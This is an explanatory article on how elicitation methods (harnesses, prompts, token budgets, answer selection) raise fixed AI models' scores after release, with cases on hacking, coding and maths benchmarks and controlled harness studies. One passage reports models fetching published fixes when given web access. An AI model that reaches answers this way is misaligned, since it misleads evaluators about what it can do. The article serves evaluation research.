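# Do claims about what an AI model can do need a date? Elicitation methods that improve after release

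## What is elicitation, and why can a released model's score rise?

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Researchers use the word mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training such a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Even if the developer leaves the weights unchanged after release, users and testers still choose what instructions to write, which software to connect, how long the model may work on a problem and which of its answers to keep. These choices affect how well the model does, and people keep finding better ones. A model can therefore score higher a year after its release than it did at first, even if nobody has retrained it.

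### What goes into a score

Four things determine a test score: the weights, the elicitation method, the budget and the tasks, including the rules for marking them. An elicitation method is a prompt, tool set, harness, rule for selecting answers or method of further training. A harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", is software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory and runs it step by step. The budget is the attempts, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the tester allows for a task.

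These inputs interact, so a score can't be divided into one part due to the method and another due to the model. For example, putting a few solved examples before a question helped large versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 but did little for small ones. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a proposal for profiling models by application, describes the same problem in chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. Answer quality can't be separated from retrieval quality, so the paper's experiments hold retrieval constant when they swap the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation set-up is only a claim about one test configuration.

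### Five kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques of the time and sorted them into five kinds.

The first is tools. On its own, a language model only turns text into text, and it answers factual questions from what it learned in training. WebGPT, a variant of GPT-3, could use a web browser. Its developers recorded people answering questions with the browser, then trained the model a little further on those recordings so that it could search, read and cite pages.

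Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. The simplest case is the solved examples mentioned above. The user gives the model three or four questions with their answers, then the real question, and the model continues the pattern.

Harnesses (Davidson and colleagues say "scaffolding") organise a model's work on longer tasks. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in April 2023, prompts GPT-4 to split a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them in a memory, carry them out and repeat the process. This loop keeps the model working towards its goal for many more steps than a single reply allows. Some harnesses let a language model do tasks it could not attempt alone, such as running chemistry experiments through laboratory robots. Models can now also write harnesses for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a "builder" model receives a set of practice cases and a weaker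 target model, designs a harness for the target, studies where the target fails and revises the harness until the gains level off.

Another kind of enhancement is choosing among candidate answers. In a majority vote, the model attempts the same problem many times and submits its most frequent answer. If fifty attempts at a sum give 5 and twenty give 4, it submits 5. The method helps when correct attempts reach the same answer while the wrong answers vary.

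The last kind is better data for fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ordinary text-cleaning software strips out much of the notation in mathematical papers. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on text that keeps this notation, and it is much better at mathematics than PaLM.

The categories overlap, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Minerva also used majority voting, and harnesses often generate several candidates at each step. Most of the techniques they could measure improved test performance as much as a fivefold or greater increase in training compute would, though they estimated this from other researchers' published results, not their own experiments. The techniques also needed little compute, with fine-tuning typically taking less than 1% of the amount used in the original training, so far more people can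 try an enhancement than can pay for a frontier training run.

### When a rise is real

A rise in score is genuine when the model does better work on the same tasks than it did before. Three changes can cause this, and they have different implications for anyone who relied on the earlier score.

A model's score may rise because somebody has invented a new elicitation method that no tester could have used when the model was released. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the events that may call for testing a model again.

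A released model's score can also rise because someone applied a known method with more care. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published guidelines that distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix removes it and also works on nearly all other tasks. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused, which a reminder in the prompt can fix. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR presents this distinction as an informed guess from experience and had not tested it experimentally. It is still useful, because a careful tester could have removed the spurious failures on release day. If a score rises later because someone fixed them, the first test was weak, and the rise is not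 evidence that methods have advanced.

The third possibility is a larger token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On a dozen problems from FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that testers already run with generous budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.

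Some of the gains from a larger budget depend on having a person or program that can recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, the larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and by 8.3 points when it was not. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered the results on most of the tests. A student using the model without an answer key would therefore see only part of the gain. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to them.

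### When only the number has moved

Other scores rise because maintainers fix mistakes in the test, even though the model performs no better. METR lists common mistakes: automatic scoring that marks correct work as wrong, missing files, and instructions with a reasonable reading that the scorer does not accept. If the old answers earn the new score when marked again with a corrected scorer, the model's performance has not changed. A missing file requires a new run, because the model never faced the intended task. Some mistakes favour the model, such as faulty code that gives credit for a wrong solution, and fixing them lowers the score. Bugs in the harness, by contrast, are part of the elicitation, so fixing one changes what the model produces.

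Leaked answers inflate scores too. The usual form is data contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. A model whose weights stay the same cannot memorise anything after release, so this contamination raises its first score as much as its second and does not explain a rise between them. But a browser may let the model find a solution posted online between the tests, and fine-tuning examples may include the test questions. Testers can also inflate a score by repeatedly adjusting a prompt or harness on the tasks they later report. AISI guards against this by using separate sets of tasks for elicitation and testing.

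Scores also vary by chance. A rerun, meaning a repeat of the same test with the same model, harness and tasks, can give a different score, so a tester who reports the best of several reruns will show a rise even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

### What has to stay the same

Using two scores to measure an improvement in elicitation assumes that both come from a fixed model, meaning one whose weights do not change between the measurements. A shared product name does not guarantee this. Anthropic gave AISI access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview. AISI's first published evaluation used the older one. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one, which was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A reader who compared the results under the shared name could easily attribute a difference to better elicitation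 when it came from different weights. The comparison needs to use the same dated version for both scores. It also needs a record of the rest of the system, because a developer can add web search or a longer memory to a product without changing the model.

Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it changes the weights, if only slightly, and on a strict reading the result is a new model. Evaluators still have good reason to consider it, because anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights (weights published for download). A thief who has stolen a closed model, or an employee with access to it, can fine-tune it too. METR therefore asks evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning before they draw conclusions, though it concedes that this matters less where there are strong guarantees that the weights will not get out. AISI's *Early lessons* includes fine-tuning among the elicitation methods,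 but the examples in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* are prompts, tools, answer selection and harnesses, none of which requires changing the weights.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the original training compute for WebGPT and about 10% for Minerva. At Minerva's level, it is hard to say whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught a new one. Below, "fixed model" means a model whose weights have not changed, and a note marks any result that involved further fine-tuning.

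### Why "it cannot" is the fragile claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a chemical weapon. Developers and governments use the result to decide whether to release the model and with what protections.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

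The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performed on a test and how well it would have performed with better elicitation methods. Its full size is unknown at the time of the test because some of those methods may not exist yet.

How much the gap matters depends on how the score is used, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose two coding assistants solve 60% and 50% of a set of problems, and better prompts would add ten points to each. A buyer who ranked them on the original scores still has them in the right order. Now suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for models that reach 20% on a set of cyberattack tasks, measures 15% and releases its model without them. The same ten points would put the model above the threshold, so it should have had the safeguards from the start. Rankings can also be misleading, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models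 usually reach higher performance at large budgets, and a small budget can hide part of their lead. But that error is less serious, because a buyer who picks the weaker product loses some money and can switch.

The claim that a model cannot do something also needs more evidence than the claim that it can. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but to show that it cannot, a tester has to show that it would fail with every method available to people who might misuse it, including people with more time or skill than the tester. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. If the model's weights are open, the developer cannot recall them after somebody finds a better method.

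## How far have the scores of fixed models risen after release?

In the best-documented cases, better methods raised a model's score by between 20 percentage points and nearly the whole scale. The headline figures can mislead because some compare two different models, and most of the later results also had a much larger budget than the earlier ones. Tracking one model's change requires looking at the individual runs. The fullest published record of these comes from a high-school-level hacking test.

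### InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF consists of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The model enters one command at a time, using the output of each to choose the next. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges when the benchmark's developers tested it in 2023. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 challenges they used, or about 30%.

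Nine months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They dropped 15 challenges, 12 of them because the necessary internet resources were unavailable, which left 85. Their main model was the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, less than four months before they reported the new score.

GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with the benchmark's original agent. That agent allowed ten turns per task, showed the model only its last five commands and their results, and cut each result off at 500 characters. Allowing ten attempts at each task, with a full reset between attempts, raised the total to 43. The agent had not changed, so the 17 additional tasks came from the extra attempts alone.

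Turtayev and colleagues then read the logs and removed obstacles. They let the model see its whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. They installed the programs it had tried to use and made it reply in a fixed format, which helped it write valid commands and submit flags correctly. The most important change was ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a loop in which the model writes down a thought about what it has seen before choosing each command. With ReAct and ten turns per task, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks. The final version allowed 30 turns and five attempts, and added a planning step before the twelfth turn. It solved 79 tasks with GPT-4o alone, and 81 when o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, wrote the plan.

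With the model fixed, GPT-4o's score therefore rose from 26 of the 85 tasks (31%) to 79 (93%). The paper's headline instead compares 95%, which two OpenAI models produced, with Google DeepMind's 29% for Gemini 1.0 on a slightly different selection of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini 1.0 in their harness, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 66-point gap is due to the model. The choice of model did matter under the original agent, where the older GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks and GPT-4o solved only 26.

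The team tested which changes had helped by starting from the version that solved 81 tasks and undoing one change at a time. Going back to the benchmark's own way of reading commands, without the fixed format, lowered the total by eight. Cutting the turns from 30 to ten lowered it by four. Removing the planning step, the extra software or the longer time limit for each command lowered it by three in each case. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the thoughts and commands lowered the total to 71, still far more than GPT-4o solved with the original agent. Chance could account for the smaller differences, because the same agent often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. None of these tests removed ReAct or cut the five attempts to one, so they don't show how much either contributed.

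This gain didn't require new methods. More than a year before this version of GPT-4o existed, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) had already tried ReAct and a plan-first method in *InterCode*, the paper that introduced the framework behind the benchmark. A careful tester could probably have achieved most of the gain on release day, so the rise mainly shows that the first tests were weak.

The team also worried about memorised answers, because an agent running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other challenges. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which suggests that the challenges were simple. The test was inconclusive, but the team concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark. Memorised flags would have helped GPT-4o with the original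 agent too, although extra turns and attempts give a model more chances to produce them. Subtracting all nine from the final 79 leaves 70.

InterCode-CTF can no longer separate strong models, because only four of its tasks were left unsolved. Turtayev and colleagues recommended that future risk assessments use harder sets of tasks.

### Project Naptime

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, had published a similar result in June 2024. It used tests from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a benchmark that Meta had released two months earlier. In these tests, a model reads the source code of a small C++ program and has to find an input that exploits a bug in it. Meta's prompt allowed the model to write only the input, without any reasoning. None of the models did very well, and Meta's researchers judged that language models in their current state were unlikely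 to disrupt hacking or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the tests were unrealistically hard in this form, since a human researcher would try something, look at the result and try again. Their harness, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt, and automatically checked every claimed solution. They reported that scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption", where 1.00 means passing every test.

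The 0.05 and the 1.00 both belong to GPT-4 Turbo. The 0.24 does not, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 on the memory tests in Meta's paper. Some other model must have set the earlier record, so the announcement understates how far GPT-4 Turbo's score moved. Glazunov and Brand give no dated version for GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta may have tested different weights. Fortunately they reran Meta's prompt themselves, which allows a closer comparison:

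| GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, with crash detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with the easy crash removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Even with a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from almost zero to 0.71, though an attempt in Naptime could involve many more steps than the single reply the model gave in Meta's test.

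GPT-4 Turbo's gain on the memory corruption tests was less than half as large as the apparent rise from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that makes memory errors crash a program more consistently, and this alone doubled the model's score under Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. They also noticed that some of the programs crashed on any character other than a letter or digit, which gave the models an easy, unintended solution. On the corrected tests, with 20 attempts for both methods, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.32 to 0.55.

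Other models gained unevenly. On buffer overflow with 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.99, but the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose only from 0.01 to 0.26. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it, raised its score to 0.72. On the corrected memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower in Naptime than with Meta's prompt when it had a single attempt (0.22 against 0.27), and scored higher only with more attempts. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before a complicated set of tools helps it, because it has to make many tool calls in a row without a mistake.

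After a perfect score in 2024, the buffer overflow tests could no longer measure improvement in the strongest models, and Project Zero moved on to real software. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that a successor system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it before release.

### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

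OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contains the most quoted example from this period. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from GitHub, the code-sharing site, along with the code. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness that retrieved passages of code for it to read, and 28.3% with a later harness, CodeR.

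The harness probably accounts for most of this tenfold difference, but nobody ran the two harnesses side by side on the same weights. OpenAI took both figures from a public leaderboard to which different teams submit results. It did not state the budget each team had used or the version of GPT-4 behind either score, and it had released more than one version by then.

The same announcement contains a rise that came from a change in the benchmark rather than in elicitation. With the Agentless harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened to remove vague bug reports and unfair tests. In a list of historical scores, this doubling would look much like GPT-4's gain from a better harness.

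SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but its maker, OpenAI, no longer treats it as one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the set increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Harnesses have changed too. In July 2025 the SWE-bench website announced that a harness of 100 lines of Python had reached 65% on Verified, so an elaborate harness may matter less for newer models than it did for GPT-4. But the research organisation Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, to its own tests in February 2026, according to the change log of its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

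### A harness that rewrites itself

People designed all the harnesses described so far. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) left most of that work to a model. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on a benchmark.

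Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, because a later improvement may build on it. The underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024, and its weights stayed frozen.

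After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, against 20.0% for the first one. The first agent could do little more than run commands and view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines, replace short passages, and make several attempts at a task, using a model to choose the best. Human designers already used methods like these. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the starting agent simple, so the 30-point gain is the difference between a bare harness and a good one of the time.

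This kind of search also tends to overstate the improvement, because it keeps whichever agent does best on the tasks used for the search. In a second experiment, Claude again rewrote the harness, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, which came from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller.

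The improved agents also worked in settings that were not part of the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench, where it scored 19.0% with the starting agent and 59.5% with the final agent developed on that benchmark. A tester who had only the starting agent would have concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better at these tasks than its predecessor, but with the final agent it scored nearly ten points higher.

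The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how others have continued this work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure defined on whole lineages of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Two results from 2026

Recent models start from much higher scores, and a good harness can still raise them a lot. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses.

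Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle. Some come from a model given the grids as text, some from a model given them as an image, and some from programs that a model writes to transform the grids. Three more model calls then act as judges, reviewing all the candidates with their reasoning and picking two. Land chose this over a majority vote because most candidates tend to share the same mistake on the hardest puzzles. In one case the judges correctly picked an answer that appeared only once among the candidates.

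ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran the system on unpublished puzzles and announced a score of 72.9% in February 2026. The better baseline for this score is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, at its highest reasoning setting. That model supplied 21 of the system's 29 candidates and all three judges, and it scored 52.9% alone. The rise is therefore 20 points, with help from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Land instead compares the system with GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, and describes both as standalone models, but his own table shows that the Gemini entry is a harness built by a company named Poetiq. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, against $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone, although Land blames part of the cost on failed calls to OpenAI's servers.

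Most of the gain seems to come from the variety of candidates. On the public puzzles, where Land could inspect the results, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. The judges accounted for eight of these, so a majority vote over the same candidates would have solved about 120. All these numbers come from single runs, because a full run cost about $2,400. Land gives no confidence intervals.

Land developed the design over several months on earlier models and submitted the finished system on 15 December 2025, the month GPT-5.2 came out. A harness that is ready before a model is released can raise the model's score almost immediately. Land notes that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, so the advantage may not last.

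The rise was larger with Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workbench for mathematicians that runs on standard Gemini models without special training. A coordinating agent divides a problem into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write and run code or attempt proofs, and reviewing agents look for errors and send the work back.

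Epoch AI tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an early-2026 model, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems written by professors and postdocs. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor its work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro itself had scored 19%. This was the highest score of any system at the time, and three of the solved problems had defeated every earlier system.

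The two scores came from different conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's standard harness, with a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system, so its score does not reflect Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Since McFadyen and colleagues raised FrontierMath scores with a larger token budget alone, a sizable part of this 29-point gain may also come from the budget. Some of the gain appears to come from the harness. On a separate internal test, for example, the co-mathematician solved a tiling problem by converting it into a logic puzzle that existing software could solve, while both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think attempted a much harder theoretical solution.

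### How representative are these cases?

The table sets each headline beside the closest available comparison on a single model.

| Source and test | Headline | Closest comparison on one model | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtayev and colleagues, InterCode-CTF | 29% to 95% | GPT-4o, 31% to 93% | Five attempts instead of one, 30 turns instead of ten |
| Glazunov and Brand, memory corruption | 0.24 to 0.76 | GPT-4 Turbo, 0.32 to 0.55 | Up to 16 steps per attempt instead of one reply |
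| OpenAI, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% to 28.3% | GPT-4, the same figures | Model version and budgets unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the same figures | The search used the same tasks |
| Land, ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% to 72.9% | GPT-5.2, 52.9% to 72.9% | Two further models, about 20 times the cost |
| Zheng and colleagues, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% to 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same figures | Gemini Deep Think, no token limit |

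Several of the starting points were poor. Meta's prompt allowed no reasoning, the original InterCode agent cut off part of the model's history, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a simple agent. A developer that had already tested its model with a good harness would have had less to gain. A computer can also check the answers in all six tests, which makes it easy to tell whether a change to the harness has helped. Methods for writing strategy papers or giving medical advice are harder to improve, and these tests don't measure how much better models could get at such work.

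Published rises are also larger than the typical result of trying, because a team that gains nothing from a new harness will rarely write a paper about it. The few failures on record appear inside papers about successes. Turtayev and colleagues built a more elaborate agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than the simpler one. Land lists discarded ideas, including hints, fixed stages of reasoning and detailed instructions, and found that the more closely a prompt prescribed how to think, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. A method that works on one model and test can also lower scores on another. Land found that forcing answers into a strict format lowered the score, although a fixed format was one of the most useful changes for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF.

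These six cases therefore show how far a score can rise, but not the average gain from a new method. Measuring that average would require controlled comparisons: running several methods on the same model with the same budget and reporting every result, including failures.

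## How is the gain from a new method measured?

To measure how much a method adds, a tester runs the same weights with and without it, on the same tasks and with the same budget. The tester also needs to repeat the runs to see how much the score varies by chance. Every comparison in the previous section lacked at least one of these controls. In 2026 several teams added them, and their results range from no detectable difference between two harnesses to a gap of more than 20 points.

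### Keeping everything else the same

The safest way to fix the weights is to run an open-weight model on one's own server, because a vendor can change the model behind its service. While Liu and Han (2026) were comparing coding harnesses for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old name. Liu and Han treated the replacement as a separate model. A tester who missed the change could have credited the new model's scores to whichever harness ran last.

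The tasks and the model's access to their answers must also stay the same. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off network access. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that for languages other than Python, the copy of the code given to the model still contained its later history, including the fix. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. A harness with a better search tool would probably find such answers more often, which would raise its score without improving bug fixing.

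Equal budgets are harder to arrange, because the harness decides how much compute to use. Liu and Han capped every attempt at 300 steps, where a step is one call to the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, their three harnesses passed 82.7%, 82.7% and 82.9% in the first run. They then rescored the same attempts, counting any that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, and the pass rates fell to 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%. They did not rerun the model under that limit, and a harness built for a tight token limit might do better than these figures suggest. Still, harnesses that look equal under a step limit can look very different under a token limit, so reports of a gain need to state which resource was held equal.

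The last control is to rerun the same set-up. Liu and Han cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran unchanged set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that the scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 3-point difference between a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that the harness affected the score.

### How small a gain can a test detect?

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help tell them apart. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. Suppose the results differ on five tasks, and the new harness passes all five. The probability that five fair tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so by the usual 5% standard the result could be chance. With six out of six, the probability is about 3%, which meets the standard.

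On a set of 45 difficult tasks, two of Liu and Han's runs typically had different outcomes on about six. A new harness would have had to succeed on all six, with the old one failing on each, for the difference to count as statistically significant. By their calculation, a set of this size detects a true difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time. A set of 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Statistical power is the ability to detect a true difference, and many published harness gains come from tests with too little of it.

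### Three harnesses and seven models

Liu and Han tested three harnesses as shipped: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They ran seven models, from the small open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, through all three on SWE-bench Verified. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks. Four also attempted most or all of the remaining 447 tasks that could run offline.

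No harness led consistently. On the hard tasks, each harness did best on two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining one. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by 0.4 to 1.5 points, which could all be due to chance. The larger set gave tighter estimates. Comparing each pair of harnesses on each of four models gave twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

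Changing the harness also altered about as many individual results as rerunning the same setup. On the hard tasks, the median share of results that flipped between pass and fail was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. If a harness gave a model a new ability, the tasks that only that harness solved should be the same in the next run. Liu and Han checked this on the two Qwen models and found 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in both runs. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and the harness that solved it changed in the other seven.

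The study also shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

One of the smaller checks compared a fixed model's scores in older and newer versions of the same harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a version of Claude Code from September 2025, and 35 or 36 in a version about a year newer. This is no detectable gain, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The old version also cost less than half as much per attempt, mainly because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

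### The exceptions

Two differences were much larger than the rest, and both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode finished 8 points behind Claude Code and 9 behind mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen's reasoning ran past the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode let the attempt end. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

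Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. First, they raised OpenCode's limit from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, and reran 41 tasks on which the first attempt had failed in this way. The success rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it, so the unmodified OpenCode passed more than half of its attempts at tasks it had previously failed. A developer who collects failures, adds a fix and reruns only those tasks will therefore see an improvement even if the fix does nothing.

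The other exception goes in the opposite direction. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, which gives OpenCode a lead of 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23). Liu and Han identify no cause. This lead is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. With the same model on the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

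### Thirty-five releases and one adapter

Two of the earlier studies that Liu and Han discuss seem to contradict each other. Months of harness development made no measurable difference in one, but a change to the software around the model more than tripled its score in the other.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from Alibaba, with the same self-hosted open-weight model. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 attempts in all. The success rate did not rise significantly from early to late releases, and some early releases did better than their successors. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

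Some releases probably did help. Those with a larger share of new features tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.44), while changes to how the harness manages the model's context often came with losses. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may also have lowered the later versions' scores, because they did more work per task. A gain of several points could also go undetected with only 50 tasks. The results do rule out that harness updates reliably add up to large gains, at least for this harness and model.

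The second result comes from Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to test general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw on bug fixing. This requires an adapter, software that passes the benchmark's task to the harness and collects the answer. Liu and Han quote scores of 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. These figures probably come from an earlier version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, since the current version gives 19.3% and 71.2%, averaged over three runs with the same model, GLM 5.1.

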